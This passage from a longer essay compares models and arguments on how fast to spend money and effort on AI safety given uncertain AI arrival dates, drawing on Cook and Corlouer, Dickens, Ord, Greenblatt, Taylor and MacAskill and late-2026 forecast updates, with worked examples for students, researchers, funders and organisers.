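Cook and Corlouer expected the first model's biggest weakness, particularly for people with long timelines, to be that it includes only research the funder pays for and leaves out research by outsiders. The omission hardly matters if outsiders do little research. But if they do a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters, because other people will determine whether AI goes well. The count of conference papers suggests that outsiders already do a great deal.

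It isn't clear whether outsiders' research is a reason to spend earlier or later. Outsiders will crowd the field later, which favors spending early. But if the problem is hard, their work could move the field towards the steep part of the curve, where a late dollar does the most good. Cook and Corlouer suggested adding outside research as a separate flow, but didn't do it.

They list other things the model leaves out. In the model, the funder can't delay AI, better AI doesn't speed up safety research, and no new donors arrive with sudden fortunes. Returns to spending also never change, although in 2022 funders lacked the staff to assess more projects and could have expanded that capacity. The model has about 40 inputs, and the numerical method may miss the best spending schedule.

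Trammell found a further mistake in the part of the model that deals with a "fire alarm", a period when everyone knows AI is about to arrive and the funder can spend quickly. The value of spending during the alarm depended on the units used for money. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending, but has not recomputed the results that include it. Trammell also questioned whether it is accurate enough to model AI safety as having one big funder. Cook thought it was, because the funders share a goal.

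### Models with people and with leftover money

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021) presents a model, developed with Trammell, of a movement that can use its money and members for direct work or recruiting. If the movement is patient and recruiting has diminishing returns, membership approaches a constant size. Spending on recruiting and direct work keeps growing, but at different rates, so one eventually takes almost all the money. If recruiting does, Sempere calls the result "Ponzi-esque", though the amount of direct work can still rise while its share shrinks.

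An earlier draft, Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2021), gives a simple test for whether direct work wins when wages and the ease of recruiting stay constant. It wins if the return on investments minus the discount rate, divided by θ (the rate of diminishing returns), is higher than the rate at which membership would grow without recruiting. With Sempere's example figures, the first number is (6% − 0.5%) / 1.1, or 5%, and membership shrinks by 5% a year without recruiting, so direct work wins easily.

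This test is of limited use for AI safety because the model has no deadline. A movement might not reach its long-run state before 2045. The discount rate includes the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but in the model the movement can't reduce that chance, though reducing it is the purpose of safety work. Sempere lists this as a gap.

Michael Dickens's model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats the arrival of AI as a deadline. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing when AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have funded enough research by then, everyone survives and the remaining money has value; otherwise, everyone dies. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, donors spend 5% a year for the first decade, and if it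 is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens's spending rate never rises above 5%, while Cook and Corlouer's reaches 35%. One likely reason is that the donors in Dickens's model want money left over for after AI arrives. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and donors spent much faster, sometimes everything at once. How quickly to spend therefore depends partly on what money will be worth after advanced AI arrives. Cook has since said that money will probably be useless then, and favours more aggressive giving.

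When a commenter asked how the model would apply to people instead of money, Dickens tried a case in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs, capacity-building returns 20% a year and the median arrival date is 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. At 20% a year, it takes about 25 years to grow from 1% of the required labour to 100%, so earlier research has little chance of being enough. But under this plan, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before anyone has done any research. Dickens was not confident of having modelled labour correctly.

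### How much it helps to know the date

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) calculates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast, using one forecast with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. In the medium-difficulty example, a funder who was sure of the 2039 forecast and switches to the 2027 one gains 35% in the money model and 45% in the capacity model. Switching from the 2027 forecast to the 2039 one gains about 20% in both models.

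When safety is hard, however, funders who were wrongly certain of early arrival gain the most from correcting their forecast, presumably because they would otherwise have used up resources that needed decades to grow. Changing one's probability by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. A funder torn between the two forecasts therefore has little reason to spend months refining the odds, while one who is certain of either has more to gain from checking.

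Cook noted that much intensive direct work also builds skills, so switching to it early sacrifices less capacity than the model implies. Cook also thought donors should push for faster spending whichever forecast they believed, because actual spending was below the best rate even for the later forecast.

### What the inputs of 2026 would change

Several inputs have changed since 2022, mostly in ways that favour faster spending. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent methods now give earlier dates, and warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right. Levin gives even odds of full automation by March 2031. That is close to Cook and Corlouer's earliest case, but the date was eight years away when they wrote and is now about four years away.

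There is also more money now than when Cook and Corlouer built their model. They started with \$4 billion for AI safety, which was a share of a larger total, and more than half of that total was Sam Bankman-Fried's. In their model, a richer funder spends a larger percentage each year because it can reach the steep part of the curve. Ten times as much money roughly doubled U, from 0.32 to 0.67. The \$1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 would be a 5% spending rate if the total were \$37 billion. A quarter of the charitable commitments linked to Anthropic would alone come to about \$37 billion, so the true rate may still be below 5%, though much of that money can't be spent yet.

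The main change in favor of spending later is that AI can now do some of the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer deciding when to pause and learn about safety. Stronger AI makes later safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to become outdated. But waiting leaves earlier systems unprotected, so the best time for a pause depends on which effect is larger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a scenario in which research capacity doubles every 12 months over an 18-month takeoff. A lab that gives research a fixed share of its computing power would have about 63% of its total research capacity in the second half of that period.

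MacAskill has cited AI's growing ability as a reason to save money. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a draft of his suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029, and later buy the work of AI systems that fully replace human labour. Carol N, writing for Manifund, thinks the donor should give 30–50% by that date. Spread evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the budget a year and Carol N's is about 9–15%.

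Carol N's main argument against waiting is that other donors will crowd the field. A donor who gives \$1 billion now might provide half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and \$10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion dollars in funding. The trillion assumes \$100 billion a year of new giving before the growth, far more than safety is likely to receive. If other donors gave safety a tenth of the \$40 billion a year that Coefficient's chief executive projected for all American philanthropy, the donor's share would fall from a half to a fifth. Waiting would still lose more than half the value at θ = 1, unless AI workers made each dollar much more productive.

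The two also disagree about what the money is for. Carol N explains that MacAskill expects some futures in which humanity survives to be far better than others, so money spent on improving them would still be useful after the most dangerous period. This makes saving more attractive, as it does in Dickens's model.

Spending can also compound. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that a grant lets an organisation grow sooner and then raise and use more money, so a donation is an investment. One commenter replied that donors will be wiser in a year, and illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose \$1 given to a favourite project now is worth as much as \$1.70 reserved for that project next year, but only as much as \$1.40 that the donor could give to anything next year. Waiting then makes sense at a return above 40%, instead of 70%. Others answered that people learn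 mostly by funding things and seeing what happens.

Some opportunities also expire. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, *We need unhobbled donors* said that a dollar given that year could achieve things a dollar given in 2028 could not. Neither of Cook and Corlouer's models can represent a particular election, because their costs change smoothly over time.

### A group that chooses every year

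A hypothetical group has ten people at the end of 2026. Each year it can either train newcomers, which makes it 25% larger, or do direct work, which adds one unit per person and doesn't fade. The group thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table shows how many units of direct work it will have done by each date. The last column averages the three results after allowing for a field that grows 20% a year, with θ = 1.

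| Plan | By 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work throughout | 10 | 90 | 190 | 10.6 |
| Train for 4 years, then direct work | 0 | 122 | 366 | 11.7 |
| Train for 8 years, then direct work | 0 | 60 | 656 | 10.7 |
| Direct work for 1 year, train for 4, then direct work | 10 | 108 | 352 | 13.4 |

Once the group allows for the field's growth, eight years of training is barely better than none. If the group averaged the units of work without that adjustment, eight years would look best by a wide margin because of the 656 units in 2045.

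The best of the four plans starts with direct work in 2027, in case AI arrives that year. If it doesn't, the group knows it probably has at least eight more years, which gives it time to train. Delaying training leaves the group with 14 fewer units by either later date. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of arrival in 2027 is above about 16%. Below that, the group should start training at once.

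Real groups can't switch so easily between training and research, because people who have spent a year on research may not want to teach, and a training programme that closes for a year loses its mentors and applicants. The likely arrival dates are also never this clear. If the probability were spread evenly over the years, no year would stand out as the one to cover, and the group would have to compare the chance that advanced AI arrives in the coming year with how much a year of training would add.

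## Choosing which timelines to work for

The group in that example gave three dates equal odds. People choosing real work have to estimate the odds themselves, as well as how much good their own effort would do at each date. The main writers on the question in 2026 disagreed about both estimates, partly because they had different kinds of work in mind.

### Reducing takeover risk or improving what follows

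In their note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of affecting the long-run future. Takeover impact comes from reducing the probability that AI takes control from humanity, and it equals that reduction multiplied by the value of the future if humanity keeps control. Trajectory impact comes from making that future better, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement multiplied by the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover, because the improvement is worth nothing after a takeover.

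Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point therefore achieves more if the future without a takeover is a good one. To compare arrival dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, given no AI takeover, as the product of four probabilities. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| Condition | AI arrives in 2027 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2045 |
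|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

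The future is thus worth more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, by 29% on Taylor's figures and 54% on MacAskill's, which they summarise as 30–50%. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in a 2035 world should aim at 2027 only if they could cut it by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2035, a cut of about 0.65 to 0.77 points would be enough.

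Most of 2035's advantage comes from the bottom two conditions. MacAskill felt "particularly un-confident" about the last one, and without it the advantage shrinks to 19% for Taylor and 30% for MacAskill. The value is lower in 2045 mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think China is more likely to lead by then and that power would be more concentrated if it did. One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. The note also gives the product of Taylor's four figures for 2045 as 0.14, but it is 0.16, so on Taylor's inputs the 2035 future is worth 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93% more.

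Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the numbers either. Before the exercise, they expected longer timelines to rank higher, and they think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They care more about the idea that planners should count both how much they can reduce the risk of a takeover and how good the future would be without one.

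Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on a person's role. For reducing takeover risk, they favour focusing on arrival dates 2 to 10 years away. People who know the field well and can start direct work at once should focus on the early end of that range, where they can probably cut the risk by more than the extra 30–50%. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend dates such as 2045 for people trying to improve the future that follows.

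That last recommendation has the weakest support, because it relies on humanity being more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late. Suppose the chance of avoiding one is 60% if AI arrives in 2027. The chance can't be more than 100% if AI arrives in 2045, so this factor can favour the later date by at most 1.67 to 1. Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether people could improve the future more or less by then, and they expect the safety community to have less influence over AI projects. If that influence halved, and this halved the improvement the community could achieve, the advantage would disappear. Anyone who also thinks AI is several times as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2045 would need another reason to choose 2045, such as field-building whose results grow faster than the field itself.

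### Ord's broad timelines

Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that nobody should be confident that advanced AI will arrive within a narrow range of years while well-informed experts still disagree, and that most experts' own forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gave a median of 2030 in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The forecast put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later, so a plan that suited only the most likely term would fail about two times in three.

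Ord agrees that people should hedge against early arrival, when the world is least prepared, and thinks governments hedge far too little. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he admits that it is hard to know how the whole field divides its effort.

In an interview in July 2026, Ord kept the median of 2038 and said that individuals don't each need to hedge. He argued that the field should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, and that each person can specialise in the period they are best placed to affect. He also warned against choosing a plan to avoid regret. Someone whose five-year project becomes obsolete overnight may feel like a fool, but the project could still have been the best choice given the odds.

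If returns diminish, this advice can be made into a rule for dividing the budget. Suppose each doubling of the money spent preparing for a given arrival date adds the same benefit if AI arrives then. The field should then divide its budget in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by the benefit of a doubling for that date. If early arrival has a 20% chance and a doubling does twice as much good if AI arrives early, the weights are 0.4 for early and 0.8 for late, so a third of the budget should go to early arrival. If the chance is 50%, the share rises to two thirds. A small funder should give everything to whichever side has less than its share. To show that the field neglects long projects, Ord would therefore need figures on its current spending and staffing as well as a forecast. Delaney has suggested collecting those figures.

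### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people, or at least most highly capable people, should focus on short timelines. Part of the reason was how likely Greenblatt thought short timelines were, with about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt didn't think that deferring to other experts would change these estimates much.

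In the rest of the reply, Greenblatt argued that safety work has more leverage if AI arrives soon. Less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work at the systems and companies that will matter. Worlds where AI arrives early are also more dangerous, and he thinks most safety work achieves more where the danger is greater. There may be a psychological benefit too, since people think more practically about events that are close.

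Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true. This asymmetry holds for some projects. A team that learns to monitor today's AI agents will still have experienced people in 2035, while a training programme that has produced no graduates by 2027 contributes nothing if AI arrives then. But the team's methods may not last. Cook's answer about language-model research implies that they lose 4% to 15% of their value each year, which would leave between about a quarter and two thirds of it by 2035. Work by a team that publishes results but trains nobody will therefore keep much less of its value if AI comes late than work by a team that takes on students.

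Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should aim at improving the future and that such work has more leverage when AI comes late. Greenblatt accepted neither claim, but was very uncertain about both.

### How dangerous the planner thinks AI is

Two of the considerations on Delaney's list depend on the overall level of risk, and one favors working for early timelines while the other favors late ones. The first, which Delaney calls firefighting, is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in worlds where AI arrives unusually early. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and that it causes a catastrophe 30% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it arrives late. Two thirds of all catastrophes then happen in the early worlds, so there is more to prevent there.

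The other is "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the few cases in which one can still win. Suppose instead that catastrophe is 99% likely if AI comes early and 60% likely if it comes late. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, a little more preparedness would raise the chance of success about 24 times as much when that chance is 40% as when it is 1%. Even if early arrival were ten times as likely as late arrival, it would still be better to work for the late worlds.

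This limits Greenblatt's claim that more dangerous worlds offer more leverage. The claim holds when comparing a 5% risk with a 50% risk, but fails when the danger is so great that a little more work hardly changes the odds. Two people with the same timeline forecast can reasonably choose to work for different arrival dates if one thinks safety is fairly easy and the other thinks it is nearly hopeless.

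Delaney gives several other reasons to work for later dates. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Some international agreements require many steps in sequence. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates may have better prospects under a later one. The best futures may need more time to prepare for. Delaney adds that a school student should focus on later dates than someone in an AI company or a key government post, even if both assign the same odds to each date.

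### Whether work for late arrival can wait

A reader of Delaney's list thought the most important argument was that safety work has to happen now if AI is coming soon, but can be postponed with little loss if AI is coming late. On this argument, people should do short-timeline work first and long-timeline work later, if AI has not arrived by then.

This is a good argument about work that doesn't compound. A paper on how to regulate the AI companies of 2045 will probably be better if someone writes it in 2040. But a recruiter who starts five years late loses five years of growth. At 20% a year, the delay divides the amount on any later date by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which reduces it by 60%. Crowding doesn't change this percentage, because both starts are compared in the same future field.

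The 20% has to be the contribution's own growth rate, m. If m is 10%, the loss from the delay is 38%. If people in the field cause a quarter of its 20% growth, the average contribution grows at 5%, and the loss is 22%. A ceiling on the field's size also reduces the loss. On the logistic curve with a full speed of 20%, the loss from a five-year delay is 54% if the field is now at 5% of its ceiling and 24% if it is at 25%. At 39%, the delay doesn't reduce later headcount, though the field still loses the work the recruits would have done in the meantime.

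Someone may have to choose whether to spend the next five years on direct work and then switch to field-building, or do the reverse. Let E be what the direct work achieves if AI arrives within five years, and F what field-building begun now achieves if AI arrives much later. Doing direct work first gains E if AI arrives early and, at 20% annual growth, loses 0.6F if it arrives late. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, direct work should come first only if E is more than 2.4 times F. If the chance is 50%, E only has to be more than 0.6 times F. The objection from waiting is therefore much stronger for someone with Greenblatt's dates than for someone with Ord's.

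### What a five-year project needs to be worth

Ord illustrates the choice with a book, which needs about five years from the first plan to the point where enough people have read it. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Greenblatt's odds, it would keep about 50%. The two disagree by less than these percentages suggest because they are forecasting different events, and AI could automate AI research some time before it could take over the world.

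Compare the book with a quick project that is useful at once and stays useful. If the quick project does equal good whenever AI arrives, the book has to be 1.25 times as valuable by Ord's dates and twice as valuable by Greenblatt's. The requirement rises if work has more leverage in early worlds, because the book can't help there at all. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before the book has its effect, and L the quick project's value in early worlds divided by its value in late ones. Then:

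advantage needed = 1 + L × p / (1 − p)

| Leverage of early worlds (L) | p = 20% (Ord) | p = 50% (Greenblatt) | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as late worlds | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Twice as much | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Five times as much | 2.25 | 6 | 21 |

Ord guesses that people whose best option takes 5 to 10 years should still choose it about half the time after allowing for timelines and neglectedness, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. In the July interview, he argued that a project is worth doing even if the risk of early arrival halves its expected value, provided it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. The table supports this, since at p = 50% a tenfold advantage is enough even if early worlds have five times the leverage. But it is hard to know in advance that a project has such an advantage.

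The quick project may also lose value before advanced AI arrives. If it kept only half its value in the late worlds, every figure in the table would fall by 0.5. With Ord's dates and equal leverage, the book would then need only three quarters of the quick project's original value to be the better choice.

### What changed in late 2026

Ord published the 1 in 5 estimate in March 2026, and several forecasts have moved to earlier dates since. In April, Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). The same month, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts got only slightly shorter in August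 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

A much larger change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

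Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

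These forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain measurement. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If AI caused the same share of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of those methods use Anthropic's own figures, so they aren't independent evidence.

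Other assessments are more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In October 2026, AI at Google DeepMind had not reached the company's alert thresholds for automated AI research. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that the company will report crossing one before the end of 2027. In contrast, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that company's early warning threshold.

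Advanced AI could still take longer to arrive because some work is hard to check. In July, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* pointed out that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and that coding is only one part of AI research. METR's rule of thumb is that models that succeed at half of a set of tasks always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Repeated attempts don't help with the tasks a model never completes, so a company would still need people for them.

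The evidence also affects leverage. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect AI progress to keep accelerating afterwards. On Taylor and MacAskill's reasoning, faster acceleration makes takeover more likely and leaves less time to use AI systems as safety researchers. Both effects raise the value of people who can start direct work immediately.

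The November forecasts make an exception for a deliberate slowdown. If AI is close to automating its own development, such a slowdown by governments or companies is one of the likelier reasons advanced AI would arrive as late as 2040. That world would probably have far more public money for safety, and so more crowding, and a great need for people who can inspect data centres and enforce agreements. Some safety work could also help bring about the slowdown. The formulas above leave this out because they treat the arrival date as something nobody can influence.

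A planner who can't decide between the forecasts should average the probabilities. Giving equal weight to Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years and to an 80% chance yields 50%, so at equal leverage a five-year project has to be twice as good as a quick one. Averaging the required advantages of 1.25 times and 5 times would give 3.1 times, which is too strict.

### A student, a senior researcher, a funder and an organiser

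The examples below use two invented sets of odds for when advanced AI arrives. The early-leaning odds are 50% for the end of 2027, 30% for 2035 and 20% for 2045. The late-leaning odds are 20%, 40% and 40% for the same dates. The examples also assume that the field grows by 20% a year and that θ is 1.

A student is choosing between a safety job now and a five-year PhD. If the PhD years produced nothing useful, the degree would have to make every later year of work 3.3 times as productive to match the job on the early-leaning odds, or 2.3 times on the late-leaning ones, and few degrees do that. If the student instead does safety research during the PhD, and it is half as useful as the job would be, the required factors fall to 2.2 and 1.6. The choice of supervisor and topic therefore matters about as much as the forecast. A student with no good job offer gives up less by starting the PhD and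 should be readier to do so.

If 2027 passes without full automation, a student with the early-leaning odds can rule out the first date, and the factor for a PhD starting then falls from 2.2 to 1.6. A student already doing a PhD should consider leaving if AI systems begin to do the research the student is training for, or if a job appears that would immediately use what the student knows.

For a senior researcher who can already test a leading company's newest models, direct work should usually come first, because few people can do it and it would matter most if the November forecasts were right. Some mentoring is still worthwhile. Half a day a week for two years takes up a fifth of a year's work. If it turns one newcomer who would otherwise have left into a capable colleague, that colleague's work makes up for the time within a few months. The researcher should spend more time teaching and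 founding teams if a slowdown begins, if they lose access to the newest models, or if AI agents take over the experiments but still can't judge which projects are worth doing.

The funder can divide money between early and late arrival in a way that one person can't divide a career. If a doubling of spending does twice as much good in early worlds as in late ones, the rule for dividing the field's budget gives two thirds to early arrival under the early-leaning odds and one third under the late-leaning odds. The funder should first find out what other donors support, then fill the gap. Within the late share, grants that train supervisors or start organisations should come first because they lose the most value if delayed, whereas research on the politics of 2045 can wait.

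Taylor and MacAskill advised funders to aim for AI arriving near 2035, but they did so before the November forecasts. A funder who accepts those forecasts should move money towards work aimed at arrival around 2027, as long as capable teams can take it. Funders can check this by seeing whether good teams are turning down money or turning away staff. If those teams can't use more money, extra grants for work on early arrival will achieve little, however likely early arrival is. New measurements from several AI companies should also affect how funders divide their money more than another estimate based on Anthropic alone.

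Suppose the organiser of a training programme can recruit either undergraduates, who will need several years before they do useful work, or experienced engineers and officials, who can start within months. Both kinds of recruit bring in others at the same rate, and the undergraduates will be ready by 2035 but not by 2027. If m is 5%, ten undergraduates are worth about two experienced recruits on the early-leaning odds and nearly five on the late-leaning odds. If m is 20%, they are worth five and eight respectively. Experienced recruits are therefore the better choice unless undergraduates are several times easier to find, which they may well be.

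The organiser can learn more about m from what former participants go on to do than from any forecast. If many of them bring in others, the organiser should take more undergraduates. If graduates are waiting a year for jobs, recruiting managers and founders would be better. The organiser should also give recruits a range of dates for the arrival of advanced AI. The news now includes reports, such as *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and people who joined because of a single predicted year may leave when it has passed.
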